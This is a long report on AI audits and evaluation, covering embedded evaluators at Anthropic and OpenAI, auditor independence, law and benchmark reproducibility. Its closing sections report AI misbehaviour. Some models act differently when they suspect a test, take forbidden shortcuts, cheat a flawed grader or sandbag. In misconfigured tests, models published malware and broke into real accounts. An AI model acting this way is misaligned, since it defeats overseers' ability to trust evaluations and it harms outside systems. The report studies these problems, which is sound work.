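| AAL-1 | Mainly what the company provides about a particular system | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
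| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Findings about risks from the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Findings about the whole company that depend less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead the auditor | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

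A developer might claim that it monitors all its internal agents. An auditor at the first level might test the monitor on agents from a list the developer supplied. At the second level, the auditor might also interview engineers and compare the list with records of computing use to see whether any agents are missing. At the highest level, the auditor would have to rule out that the developer had deliberately kept a group of computers out of those records, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Until someone works out how, every AI audit will rest partly on trust that the company isn't hiding something important.

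Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal. All three evaluate models using non-public access and stand to get more work if companies adopt it. That is no reason to reject the proposal, since its assessment of current audits, including their own, is unflattering. METR was once careful to avoid the word "audit", explaining in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

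### The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee level" access. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

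Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The table compares the main terms.

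| Clause | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for assessing risk | A separate, agreed task for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require some redactions; METR can disclose that it did, and whether they mattered to its findings | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information; Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how these affected their conclusions |
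| Delay | METR published an assessment of October 2026 on 5 November | OpenAI can ask an assessor to delay publication |
| Publication | METR publishes its reports, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish their own findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Funding | METR lives on donations, and AI companies give it access and free use of their models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs, devices and workspace |

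As Boero (2026) emphasised in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the lack of a veto is the most important of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic's other evaluators, however, get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

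Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and can decline requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

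Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise calls the pilot much more restrictive than what Altman promised. OpenAI says the pilot fulfills its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

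Two of the publication rules could hide important findings. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentioned that a team had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

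The restriction on Transluce is harder to work around. Transluce will examine at least one model that isn't yet public, but only OpenAI and its oversight committee will see the results. Unreleased models are among those outsiders would most like to know about, because several of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened while it was training or evaluating its agents.

### What redaction leaves

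METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

The motive for the redactions is reasonable, because a description of how a company speeds up its research would interest its competitors, and publishing it might make the race between them more dangerous. But redacting the evidence leaves readers little way to check the conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are quite uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts would most want to see the evidence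 when it is this ambiguous, and they might interpret it differently.

METR lists which important pieces of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If it hadn't been allowed to do that, the report would have looked far better supported than it was. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from cases noted in the text, none of the companies had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. The two reports cover different subjects, and research speed may be the more sensitive one. Still, evaluators with deeper access will probably see more that they can't publish.

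### Independence and payment

A lack of independence can weaken an audit even if everyone involved is honest. In an invented example, a strict auditor gives a favourable report to 95% of companies with sound practices and 20% of those with unsound ones, while a friendlier auditor gives one to 95% and 80%. If half of the companies are unsound, a company with a favourable report from the strict auditor has about a 17% chance of being unsound, compared with about 46% for the friendlier auditor. This is why readers care about who wrote a report as well as its findings.

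On 18 September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and several people who work for evaluators. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and control what they write. AI companies don't own them, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings.
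- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can publish their findings, evidence, methods and terms of access. Redactions are temporary and protect only critical interests, such as privacy and intellectual property.
- Companies can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding will survive such conclusions.
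- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

OpenAI meets the first half of the second condition by inviting four organisations, but Transluce's description of its access suggests that the pilot doesn't meet the fifth. The ban on publishing results about internal models also goes further than the letter allows. Anthropic comes closer on access. Whether its November redactions were acceptable depends on whether protecting a lead over competitors counts as a critical intellectual property interest, and on whether Anthropic eventually lifts them.

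Critics also doubt METR's independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

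METR's record is partial evidence against the charge about friendship. In its review of the February Risk Report, METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. METR also says that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers judge a report but doesn't remove bias. The staffing problem may shrink, since METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But more money won't give METR power over Anthropic. An AI company can respond to a critical report by declining to renew a voluntary arrangement, an option that a bank doesn't have with its supervisor.

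Money creates a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), and acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want customers to trust the technology. Losing Anthropic's fees might not hurt a company of Accenture's size much, but the people doing the evaluation may worry more about losing their main client.

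Auditors can avoid this problem by refusing payment, as Transluce has done for its pilot, but donors then have to cover the cost. This may work for a handful of organisations auditing a few companies. It would be an unreliable way to fund audits of a whole industry, because donors can lose interest and may have their own views about AI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that the government oversee a clearinghouse that accredits auditors, collects fees from AI companies that opt in, and assigns each company an auditor. Companies would still pay for audits, but they couldn't choose the auditor or reward a lenient one with more work. The memo compares the current practice, in which companies evaluate themselves or select a vendor, to letting toy manufacturers certify their own toys.

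Neutral assignment deals with the incentive directly and seems the most useful part of the plan. The opt-in fee is weaker, because the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers made membership worth having. The memo also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. It concludes that private auditors should do the work under government oversight, but a clearinghouse under the same government could face the same pressure. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

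### Why access is not enough

Even a fully independent evaluator with access to every department could produce a useless report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results of the new arrangements are useful. To turn a company's logs into evidence, an evaluator has to decide what to look for, draw a fair sample, measure how often the method misses a problem, and say what result would have counted against the company. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

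Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. Financial auditors check accounts that follow agreed rules, but AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because training has taught it to do well on such tests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found similar doubts about the science, along with the doubts about independence.

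If Cotra is right, an audit of these risks depends heavily on expert judgement, and redaction does more damage than it would in accounting. A reader can accept a confidential check of a company's sums because any competent accountant would get the same answer, but competent AI researchers may disagree about the same evidence.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial solution in which developers state specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Specific claims give evaluators something more definite to check than a claim that a model is "aligned". Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design and will examine, among other claims, the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear attempt would refute it. If the evaluators find none, they can report how many records they searched and how well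 their search detected planted examples.

A claim can be precise and still be the wrong one to audit. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For instance, a company might point to a clean security audit when parents complain about what its chatbot told their children. Most of the embedded work announced in late 2026 concerns misbehaving models and the controls on them. That is a sensible place to start, given the year's incidents, and GovAI also recommends starting with monitoring, security controls and alignment. But this work wouldn't show whether the pharmacy's customers understand their doses.

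GovAI also wants assessments to be continuous, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to raise urgent concerns. A pilot of six weeks or four months can show that the arrangement works, but not that the company behaves the same way after the evaluators leave.

### What the law requires

Few of these checks are compulsory. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites one exception, a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, which suggests that requiring an audit is not enough.

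The Federation of American Scientists names four other laws that are making evaluation a central part of AI governance: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5. A law can do this without requiring outside evaluators. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, but their own staff can do it. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but a developer can comply by saying that none were.

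Impact assessments have a firmer legal basis in Europe, where data protection law requires an organisation to carry one out before using personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. This could well include a chatbot that collects medical details. However, the organisation can do the assessment itself.

American politicians and companies have proposed several stronger systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry plans. The proposals include audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, and a government body that approves systems before release. Federal policy on access to new models has so far relied on cooperation. The scheme in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, and the White House Accord is a pledge.

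## Whether different evaluators get the same result

A law can require a developer to evaluate its model without specifying how. If a regulator repeats the developer's test, the two may get different scores, even with the same questions and the same model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a case from 2023, when people had reported both 63.7 and 48.8 as LLaMA 65B's score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. The difference came from the testing software, which sets the wording of each prompt and the method for reading the model's answer.

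Suppose the pharmacy and a health regulator put the same 500 dosage questions to the chatbot's model, and it scores 91% in the pharmacy's test but 84% in the regulator's. The pharmacy may have given the model a dose calculator, three tries at each question, or more time. Its judge may have accepted "two tablets" where the regulator's judge required milligrams. They may also have tested different versions, because a model can change while its name stays the same. Until someone has checked these explanations, the gap isn't evidence that the pharmacy cheated or that the regulator made a mistake.

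### How much the set-up matters

A small change to a test can hide a real difference between models. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from a list. After OpenAI's report, SecureBio, which built the test, recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The format may not explain the whole discrepancy, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. Still, a reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at a skill that matters for biological weapons.

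Agents are even more sensitive to the set-up. An agent needs software that gives the model tools, returns the results of its actions and controls when it stops. Batzner and colleagues compared two such programs, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, on a test called CORE-Bench Hard. Claude Code cost less with both Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, but it substantially raised accuracy with one model and lowered it with the other. An evaluator who used the same program for both would have favoured one model over the other. The research group Epoch AI therefore reports results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, for each combination of model and agent software.

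The computing resources available to an agent can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least resources, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). According to a summary on the blog gu-log, the engineers tried six settings, from a strict limit on each task to no limit, and kept the model, software and tasks the same. Under the strict limit, a task could fail because a program briefly needed more memory than it was allowed, however good the agent's work was. The best models on such leaderboards are often only a few points apart, so a difference in resources could change which one ranks first.

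Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of spare capacity and then chose limits that don't affect the final results. Agents now run into fewer timeouts and errors than they did in version 3.0.

Evaluators also need to know which version of a benchmark each score comes from. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a corrected version, 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by up to 12 points. Anyone comparing a new agent's score on 2.1 with an old agent's score on 2.0 could mistake the corrections for progress. But the ranking of the 19 agents barely changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two orders, where 1 would mean no change. A benchmark fault that affects all agents similarly distorts a comparison much less than a set-up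 that suits only some of them.

### Variation from one run to the next

Repeating a test with an identical set-up can also produce a different score. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two kinds of agent software. Most papers report a score based on one attempt per task. In this data, such a score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which attempt was counted.

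The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that should remove chance from the model's choice of words. Some chance remains, partly because providers process many users' requests together, which can slightly alter the calculations. With an agent, one different word early on can lead to different actions later.

If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. The scores of two equally good agents would differ by at least 3 points about one time in six, so a developer could announce an improvement that didn't exist. If the developer ran each agent five times and compared the averages, a gap that large would appear by chance only about once in 600 comparisons.

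### How often anyone checks

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had published results, so nobody could tell whether another evaluator would have got the same score.

Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. In a broader count of every pair with more than one reporting party, the share was 7.2%. Neither figure allows for chance variation, which may fully explain some gaps of that size, as the results for agents on SWE-bench Verified show. The collection also overrepresents English-language tests and leading models. Overall, the collection is better evidence that checks are rare than that evaluators usually disagree.

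When somebody does check, an average score may not reveal what went wrong. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 benchmarks from HELM, a broad collection of tests from Stanford University, on three models and compared the results with the official records answer by answer. They found several different problems:

- On one benchmark, a change in the order of the data had led the same software to select different test examples, so the two sets of results had nothing in common.
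- On another, the official records contained empty replies from a model called Pythia, which had scored zero, while the new run produced real replies with low scores.
- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of individual scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary chance.

Governments sometimes test a model together. In July 2026 the British and American AI institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. One test, reported with 95% confidence intervals, measured whether models can turn a known software weakness into a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, NIST, 2026). Joint testing avoids conflicting official results, but to find out whether their methods agree, institutes have to test the same model separately before comparing findings.

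### The network's guidance

The two institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members come from nine countries and the European Union. The network completed its first best practice document when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), agreement between the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare.

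*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade. The table applies the paper's main steps to a regulator that wants to test the model behind the pharmacy chatbot.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What the regulator might do |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the objective | States the purpose and defines the construct, including what it leaves out | Tests whether the model gives adults correct doses of common medicines, and excludes children's doses |
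| Choose tests | Reads sample questions and checks their difficulty, number, quality and risk of contamination | Rejects a test on which every model scores 99%, and chooses one with 500 harder questions |
| Design the protocol | Decides on prompts, settings and scoring rules | Writes questions as customers would, and uses one answer key for all models |
| Run elicitation experiments | Looks for prompts and settings that show the ability it wants to measure | Tries several prompts on some of the questions and keeps the others for the final test |
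| Run and debug | Starts with small runs, reads the logs and investigates odd results | Finds that a length limit cut off some answers, and repeats the affected questions |

A prompt chosen during elicitation needs to be scored on questions that weren't used to choose it, because it may have scored highest by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest score will be nearly 4 points above their true score. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes this bias.

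As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final test. The regulator could use 5, 375 and 120 of its 500 questions. Counting only the 120 test questions makes the final score fairer but less precise. With a score of 80%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 7 points each way, compared with 3.5 points if all 500 questions counted. With a larger set of questions, the evaluator could use a much smaller share for tuning.

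### The same prompt or the best prompt

The network distinguishes between generating a model's outputs and scoring them. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and judge for every model.

The evaluator's purpose determines whether every model should also get the same prompts and settings. Suppose the pharmacy is choosing between two models. With the instruction "reply with a number only", model A answers 84% of the dosage questions correctly and model B answers 78%. But model B does better when it can work through the calculation first, and when the evaluator uses the best prompt found for each model, A scores 85% and B scores 93%.

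The pharmacy should choose A if its software can accept only a number, because the first comparison is then the useful one, and B if it can change the software. A government that wanted to know whether either model could help a criminal would also need the best prompts, because a criminal can keep trying different ones.

When every model gets the same prompts, anyone can repeat the test, and the result doesn't depend on how hard the evaluator worked on each model. A developer that spends a month finding the best prompt for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's can produce an impressive comparison that is weak evidence of which is better. But a shared prompt may happen to suit one model better than another. In this example, the instruction to reply with a number hid most of B's ability.

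A reasonable compromise is to spend the same time and money on eliciting each model's best performance, and to publish scores from both the common prompt and the best prompts. The network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they rejected and why, though it doesn't require this compromise.

Evaluators can't avoid these experiments by choosing the most powerful settings. The network observes that letting a model reason for longer generally improves its performance. But the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project by Kapoor and others, ran nine models on nine benchmarks with the same test software and found that more reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most cases. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones, but it shows why evaluators should test whether more reasoning helps.

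### What the guidance leaves out

The network's document doesn't cover red-teaming, uplift studies, tests by specialists, open-world evaluations, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to build a new test. It also excludes agents, although many of its practices apply to them and it refers readers to other guidance. This is a large gap because agents account for many of the worst disagreements between evaluators. The network plans to give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

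How to interpret the results is also out of scope. The pharmacy and the regulator could follow every step, agree on a score of 84%, and still disagree about whether a model that gets about one dose in six wrong should advise customers.

The network built on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to automated benchmarks that covers choosing tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). It doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a main objective alongside accuracy, since a focus on what models can do may leave out how consistently they do it.

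The NIST centre that wrote the draft, then called CAISI, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 24 November it released a draft guide on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Both guides are voluntary.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories' model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (safety and security chapter, Appendix 3). A score alone could not meet that standard, because nobody can reproduce a test without knowing its settings. Nobody seems to have published figures on how well signatories comply, and outsiders would struggle to produce them from what developers usually make public.

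### What evaluators publish

Canada's AI safety institute wrote guidance to accompany the network's document. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators be as open as possible and at least state the test's purpose and method, the exact model and its settings, the limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. Almost every score should have a confidence interval.

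The Canadian guidance also lists what to withhold, including working attack methods and questions that contain dangerous knowledge. An evaluator can give different readers different amounts of detail. The developer might get the prompts that broke its model, a government institute might get them under suitable controls, and the public might get a general description of the test.

Some researchers have turned such advice into shared formats. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria in six categories, covering matters such as how the evaluators elicited the model's abilities and how people do on the same test. Reed and colleagues checked developers' reports on three models from spring 2025 (o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) against these criteria. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were fully met by at least one report for some test, and another eight were partly met. No report met the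 other seven. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a specific result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

These reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether developers follow it. McCaslin also helped to write STREAM. But Reed and colleagues chose the three reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so other developers' reports were probably worse. The developers could learn from one another. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no confidence intervals.

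Every Eval Ever, a common format and public collection of results, covers many more subjects. Each entry records who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. It can also include every question and answer. Software converts results from popular testing programs, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, the collection keeps both.

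The format can only record what evaluators disclose. Reuel and colleagues, who drew on this collection, found that 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary benchmarks, they looked for only two settings, temperature and the maximum length of a reply. For agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and limits, which were missing every time.

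Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the developers' entries included none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have mentioned a setting in a document that the collection didn't capture, so the true gap could be smaller. The figures also predate the network's guidance, and it is too early to tell whether the guidance has changed reporting practices.

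### Open tests and secret tests

Publishing everything would make tests easy to check but also easy to train for. Because Terminal-Bench's tasks were public, Buchanan and colleagues could find that nearly a third of them were faulty. If a secret test had the same share of faulty tasks, outsiders would see only the scores and might never find out. But publication exposes a test to contamination, and developers can also use its questions to generate similar ones for training.

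The Canadian institute proposes publishing part of a test and keeping the rest with an impartial body. If a model scores 92% on the public questions and 78% on equally difficult secret ones, contamination is a likely explanation. Experts still disagree about how much to keep secret, but the institute thinks only withholding a large proportion can substantially reduce the risk of contamination.

NIST has started the AI Technology Evaluation, a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for secret tests on data that they haven't seen (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, July 2026). The first phase accepts only a few outside models and tasks, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

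An evaluator that keeps its questions secret can still explain how it wrote and checked them, publish an example, and let a few trusted outsiders examine the rest. It could also release each year's questions after replacing them. Critics would then find any faults a year late, which is a reasonable tradeoff for a test that developers couldn't train for while it was in use.

### The cost of repeating a test

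Cost is one reason so few people repeat tests. The original HELM of 2022, which tested many language models, cost about $100,000, according to a summary of Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The 21,730 task attempts for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000. That is less than $2 per attempt, but agent benchmarks contain many tasks, and some take a long time.

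Hugging Face reported in April 2026 that running a leading model once through GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, can cost $2,829 before savings from reusing repeated text. At that price, five runs would cost about $14,000. The choice of agent software also affects the cost. In another set of tests, which cost $22,000 in total, the most expensive set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks.

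These prices favour developers, who can afford to run a test many times, over the university groups and small organisations that might check their results. Shared records let researchers reanalyse old answers without paying for new ones. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the results in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the more expensive agent tests.

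Evaluators can also use fewer questions. For ordinary benchmarks, researchers have cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Agent tests are harder to shorten because their tasks are more complex. The French institute in the network recommends that evaluators with little money first identify which results would change a decision, then start with a light test to see whether a more thorough one is worthwhile.

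## When a model can tell that it is being tested

Two evaluators can run the same test, get the same score and still be wrong about how a system behaves in use. If drivers slow down only for speed cameras, every camera will record lower speeds than people usually drive. A test of the pharmacy chatbot will mislead in the same way if the model behaves better whenever it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness.

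Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice to one in every 100 customers who ask about painkillers, but recognises nine tests in ten and makes no mistakes in those. Its failure rate in tests would be 0.1%, so it would pass 520 tests in a row more often than not. If it couldn't recognise tests, it would have about a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. The upper bound calculated from a clean run would be correct for the tests but too low for customers. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the failure rate in tests.

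### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

A model may be able to tell a test from real use, may write that it suspects a test, and may behave differently because of that suspicion. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. The real purpose was to test alignment, meaning whether a model keeps to what people intend, including the limits they set. The researchers measured separately whether a model mentioned this purpose unprompted and whether it could identify it when asked. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but it named alignment 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for.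 The question may have prompted a guess that played no part in the run, but the gap is wide enough to show that counting a model's remarks can greatly underestimate what it can recognise.

A model may also say that it is being tested when it is not. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI found reasoning about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, although that traffic was real work.

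Anthropic has tried to detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words. For the system card (the developer's report on a new model) of Mythos 5.2, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Of the transcripts, 43% scored that high, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the system card for giving little or no indication of how the choices changed. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the tests made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

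The effect of test awareness on behaviour matters most, and it doesn't always make the model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. In an experiment, telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

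A small experiment on a newer model fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The added line revealed the test's objective as well as its existence, which may be why it had an effect. The author calls the comparison very tentative because it used one task and the work took a couple of days. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, which suggests that its good results on deliberate traps overstate its honesty.

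Developers could run such paired tests routinely. A model's awareness of being tested does not distort the results if it behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance. Developers therefore need not aim for a model that never suspects a test.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model might also deliberately underperform on a test to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If a developer chooses safeguards based on a model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge, a model that sandbagged would get weaker safeguards than it needs.

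UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that models can sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted to, but found no evidence of them attempting this spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Developers have since released much stronger models, so the second finding needs regular checking, which is hard because a low score doesn't show whether the model underperformed deliberately. In December 2025, UK AISI also published an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. The organisers of such games know which models are underperforming, so they can count a method's misses and false alarms.

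### Taking reality for a test

Two sets of incidents in 2026 showed that a model can make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test.

Anthropic published an assessment of the first set in September. It covers four incidents in cybersecurity tests, in which models had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environments were misconfigured and gave them access. The table shows the three incidents that Anthropic has studied in depth. The fourth involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

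| Model | What it did | What it wrote about its surroundings | What happened in replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | The internet was simulated | Hints that the internet was real didn't change its actions, but a flat statement did |
| An internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | It was on a replica of the whole internet | It usually carried on, so stopping may have been luck |
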